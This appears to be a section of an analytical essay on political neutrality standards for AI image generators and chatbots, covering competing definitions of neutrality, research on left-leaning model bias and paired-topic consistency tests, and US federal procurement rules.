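The argument that doing nothing can favor one side is strongest against neutrality of effects. If hardly anyone had seen the gun lobby's pictures and everyone had seen its opponents', a generator that refused both sides would preserve the opponents' advantage. The argument is much weaker against neutrality of treatment, since a referee who applies the same rules to both teams isn't biased just because one team is better. Fisher and colleagues allow for something like this when they discuss the alternative view that people who accept values such as tolerance may be able to justify political principles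 without declaring one way of life superior.

In any case, their practical conclusion doesn't depend on strict impossibility. They quote the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and propose eight approximations. Refusal, avoidance and reasonable pluralism are three of these. The others would require different things of an image generator:

- *Output transparency* means labelling a biased result as biased. The generator could deliver the vigil with a note that campaigners for stricter laws often use such scenes.
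- *Uniform neutrality* means giving the same response whoever asks. A user in Texas and a user in Massachusetts would get the same range of pictures.
- *Reflective neutrality* means matching the user's own politics, so a gun owner might get the shooting range.
- *System transparency* means publishing the whole system's known leans, perhaps on a "political nutrition label" with separate entries for different kinds of issue.
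- *Neutrality through diversity* means having many systems with different biases, as a country can have newspapers of the left and the right.

Uniform and reflective neutrality are nearly opposites. Uniform neutrality requires a service to give the gun owner and the campaigner the same pictures, while reflective neutrality requires it to give each the picture expected from their politics, so a service that met one requirement would fail the other. Both still count as approximations of neutrality, which supports the claim that neutrality has no single meaning.

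Fisher and colleagues write each approximation as a formula, and an auditor can adapt some of these for images. For uniform neutrality the formula is

M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

where M is the system, x is the request, and K and L are two sets of information about the user, such as their locations. Two pictures from an image generator will differ even when K and L are the same, so the auditor would have to compare the shares of pictures that favour each side. If 40 percent of the Texan user's pictures and 42 percent of the Massachusetts user's favoured stricter laws, a sample of ordinary size couldn't distinguish the two.

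The formula for diversity needs more care:

Var({Mᵢ(x)}) > k

This requires the systems' outputs to vary by more than some threshold k. Suppose three generators have net leans of −30, 0 and 30 points on gun policy, with positive numbers favouring stricter laws. Their variance is 600. Three generators with leans of 10, 40 and 70 points also have a variance of 600, although all three favour stricter laws. The formula measures how far apart the systems are, so an auditor would have to check separately that they lean in both directions. Fisher and colleagues think the required variety doesn't exist yet, since most language models lean liberal.

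### Must a harmless and honest model lean left?

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that trying to remove language models' left lean is a mistake. Companies commonly train chatbots to be helpful, harmless and honest. To make them harmless, they discourage hate speech, harassment and exclusion, and Hagendorff sees these aims as closely tied to progressive ethics. The training goals don't include loyalty, authority or sanctity, which conservatives tend to give more weight.

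To make chatbots honest, companies train them to follow the best evidence. People on the far right more often reject expert findings on climate change and vaccines, so an honest chatbot will contradict them more often. Hagendorff cites research in which training models to be more truthful increased their left-leaning bias. In this view, researchers who complain about the lean are asking companies to make their models less harmless or less honest.

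The point about honesty is the stronger one. An auditor who counts every meme that mocks climate denial as liberal will penalise a generator partly for being right, and a sensible standard of neutrality should not require false pictures. But honesty settles less about values, because someone can know how many people die from gunshots each year and still think that the freedom to own a gun matters more.

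The point about harm is weaker, because people on both sides of most contested issues claim to be preventing it. Supporters of gun control point to the people who get shot, while opponents point to those who might have been robbed or killed if they had been unarmed. On abortion, the two sides disagree about who can be harmed. A company has to answer such questions before it can train a model to avoid harm, and Hagendorff offers no reason why the left's answer must be correct in each case.

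Hagendorff cites studies that associate left-leaning governments with better public health, less inequality and less military conflict. These are mostly correlations, and regions with different governments also differ in wealth and in many other ways. Even if left-leaning governments did cause better health, it wouldn't follow that the left's position on handguns is correct.

The word "inevitability" is also too strong. OpenAI and Google both train their models to be harmless and honest, but in the *Washington Post*'s test, GPT-5.5 usually argued only the left-leaning side, while Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always presented both. Such training therefore makes a lean likely at most. Hagendorff also says the lean originates in this training, which follows pretraining, but Rozado found that base models, which have not yet had it, leaned slightly left on three of four measures.

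*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* gives a practical answer to the objection that making a model more balanced must make it less helpful. The researchers trained a language model to frame left-wing and right-wing topics alike, and it became both more balanced and more helpful. They say the method targets only the contested gap between left and right framings and leaves consensus positions alone. Neither of their two main measures covers whether the model stayed equally honest.

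Fisher and colleagues take a position between the two. Like Hagendorff, they worry that giving opposed views equal space can make a poorly supported view look credible, so they would include only reasonable ones. This problem arises less often with pictures than with text. The pictures of the vigil and the shooting range don't contain false statements, so honesty isn't a basis for choosing between them. The exceptions are pictures that contain factual claims, such as a chart of murder rates or a scene from history.

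### Comparing paired topics

The consistency paper also has the most developed test of whether a model treats two sides alike. It uses 50 pairs of topics with similar roles in American politics, such as socialism and capitalism, Obama and Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. For each pair, the researchers use the same wording to ask a language model to argue for and against both topics. GPT-5.5 judges the answers on two measures.

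For "sentiment consistency", the judge compares the two answers and looks for 38 techniques of slanted writing, such as cherry-picking facts or describing only one side's worst supporters. It rates the difference in treatment as no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. For "helpfulness consistency", it rates each answer separately as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful. The researchers average each set of ratings and convert the average to a percentage.

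The researchers use both measures because a model can do well on one and still give bad answers. A model that hedges everything gives balanced but useless answers. One that adopts whatever view the prompt invites gives helpful answers, but the researchers regard each of them as manipulative. A campaigner might reply that the prompt asked for one-sided arguments. The test conflicts on this point with the standard of doing what every user asks.

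| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

If the three verdicts on bias count as 100, 50 and 0 percent, a model with slight bias on every pair would score 50. All the commercial models in the table did worse than that. Qwen3-14B, a small model that anyone can download, outperformed them after training on only about 1,000 prompts. GPT-5.5 judged its own answers as well as the others', but the researchers report that other judges ranked the models in the same order.

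The second measure's name is misleading because it averages helpfulness without comparing the two sides. A model that was always fully helpful on gun control and only partially helpful on gun rights would score 75 percent, and so would a model that split its fully helpful answers evenly between them. An auditor checking for equal treatment should report the difference between the sides as well as the average.

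Anthropic's public test of even-handedness does make that comparison, pairing requests from opposite sides of a dispute and checking whether a model helps with both or declines both. In the consistency researchers' run, the trained Qwen scored 98 percent, GPT-5.5 scored 90 and Grok 4.3 scored 53. When they tried the instructions on even-handedness that Anthropic gives its Claude models, the answers became more balanced and less helpful at about the same rate.

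An image version of the paired test could use the same topics as the text version. The auditor would request many pictures of each of four posters: for gun control, against gun control, for gun rights and against gun rights. The refusal and fidelity gaps would replace the helpfulness score. The 38 techniques would also need replacing, since most concern words. A visual list might include camera height, lighting, facial expressions and whether one side gets a cartoon while the other gets a photograph.

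Pairs of images would be harder to judge than pairs of texts. Two essays can have the same structure and a similar number of caveats, but good posters for gun control and gun rights may differ in mood, with one showing grief and the other pride. A coder who marked that difference as bias would be penalising the generator for making two good posters. Coders would do better to assess qualities that both posters should have, such as whether the people look dignified and whether that side's own campaign would be glad to print it. Campaigners from each side could answer the second question for their own posters. The pairs in the text test come from American and Western politics, so an auditor elsewhere would have to find new ones.

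A further problem with training a generator to be consistent is that it could become biased if the reference examples were not equally extreme. To train Qwen, the researchers had another model write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer for each topic, and they gave the highest reward to answers halfway between. They acknowledge that if one reference answer is more extreme than the other, the trained model will learn a skewed midpoint. The same would happen with pictures. On the scale used earlier for Motoki and colleagues' images, a gentle left-wing picture at −3 and a harsh right-wing one at 8 have their midpoint at 2.5, so training towards it would push the pictures to the right.

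### What current rules require

AI-generated images helped prompt the most prominent American rule, but it doesn't apply to image generators. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), begins with several complaints about AI models, including that one changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders when users asked for images, and that another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people.

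The order then tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The models must be truthful when users seek facts or analysis, and must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can easily find out about them. The order defines a language model as a model that produces "natural-language responses", which leaves out systems that produce only pictures.

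Even for language models, the neutrality principle is mostly about intention and openness. An unplanned lean learned from web captions wouldn't obviously break the rule, and an audit of finished pictures can't show what a developer intended. Companies can meet the order's requirement to be open about ideological judgments by publishing documents such as their system prompts and evaluations. If an agency applied this requirement to an image service, the instructions for rewriting prompts would be the most useful thing to disclose.

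The government's guidance on the order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), tells agencies that buy tools for generating images or voices to use it "where practicable" when deciding which documents to request. Agencies may also choose to apply the full requirements to these tools. For language models, they must request basic documents and a way for users to report biased outputs. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. The guidance doesn't prescribe a test for images or a passing score for text, and it expires in December 2027 unless the government extends it.

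The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys much of what federal agencies use, spent most of 2026 turning the principles into a contract clause. The wording first became stricter, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. In March, the proposed clause required contractors to make commercial efforts to ensure that their systems followed the principles, and in June it required them to ensure it. A coalition led by EPIC, an American privacy organisation, objected that the draft cited "objectivity" and similar concepts without explaining how developers should measure them.

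The final version drops much of this. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared, along with the ban on partisan judgments. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make their language models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. But the government keeps the right to run automated checks for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", among other things. An illustration that favors one political side in response to a neutral prompt would probably count as unsolicited ideological content.

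The clause could apply to such an illustration, depending on the product that made it. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause covers chatbots and other products in which a language model is a material feature. A chatbot that also makes pictures could therefore fall under it, but an image generator with no language model probably wouldn't. Wiley mentions no test for images.

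OpenAI's rules combine several of the six standards. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company encourages its models to answer politically sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda". The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists two rules from an early 2025 version: the model should assume an objective point of view, and it should present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. Together they suggest objectivity for people who ask a neutral question and cooperation for people who want one side's view. According to OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025), the purpose is to help people make up their own minds.

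It is fairly easy to picture an objective essay, which can report what each side believes. An objective illustration could show almost anything from the Capitol to the man with the handgun, and the public tests don't clarify what it should show. According to the consistency paper, OpenAI's political bias test scores single responses for five kinds of bias and doesn't compare how helpful the model is to each side. OpenAI's election page mentions no test for images, and Anthropic's test uses written answers.

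Google has come closest to discussing the problem for images, because it had to explain the Gemini affair. In that explanation, Raghavan applied different standards to different requests, but none of them would settle what to draw for an article on gun control.

### What an audit can decide

Once a company or government has chosen a standard, an auditor can usually find out whether a generator meets it. In the earlier example, 200 pictures about gun laws had a net lean of 15 points towards stricter laws, with a margin of error of 11. Suppose the generator also refuses no requests and makes equally good posters for both sides when asked. The table uses the invented opinion survey from above.

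| Standard | Result |
|---|---|
| Refuse contested subjects | Fails, because it drew every picture |
| Do what every side asks | Passes |
| Treat mirrored requests equally | Passes |
| Equal numbers for each side (lean of 0) | Fails, leaning towards stricter laws |
| Match opinion, present laws counted as neutral (lean of 40) | Fails, leaning away from stricter laws |
| Match opinion, present laws counted as opposition (lean of 10) | Consistent with the target |
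| Follow established fact | Unknown, because coders recorded stance and not accuracy |
| Offer several viewpoints | Fails, because each user got one picture |

The counts are the same in every row. Critics on the left and right could both cite this audit as proof of bias without making an arithmetic error. Generating more images would narrow the margin of error but would not reduce their disagreement.

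Measurement can still inform the choice of a standard by showing the drawbacks of each one. A company that offered users like the journalist three pictures could record how often they picked the one that matched their own politics. If nearly all of them did, offering several viewpoints would have little advantage over reflecting each user's politics, at least for the people who see the published pictures. A company considering refusal could count the teachers and journalists who would lose their illustrations. How much those losses matter compared with the risk of taking a side is a political question, and people who disagree about gun control may well disagree about that too.
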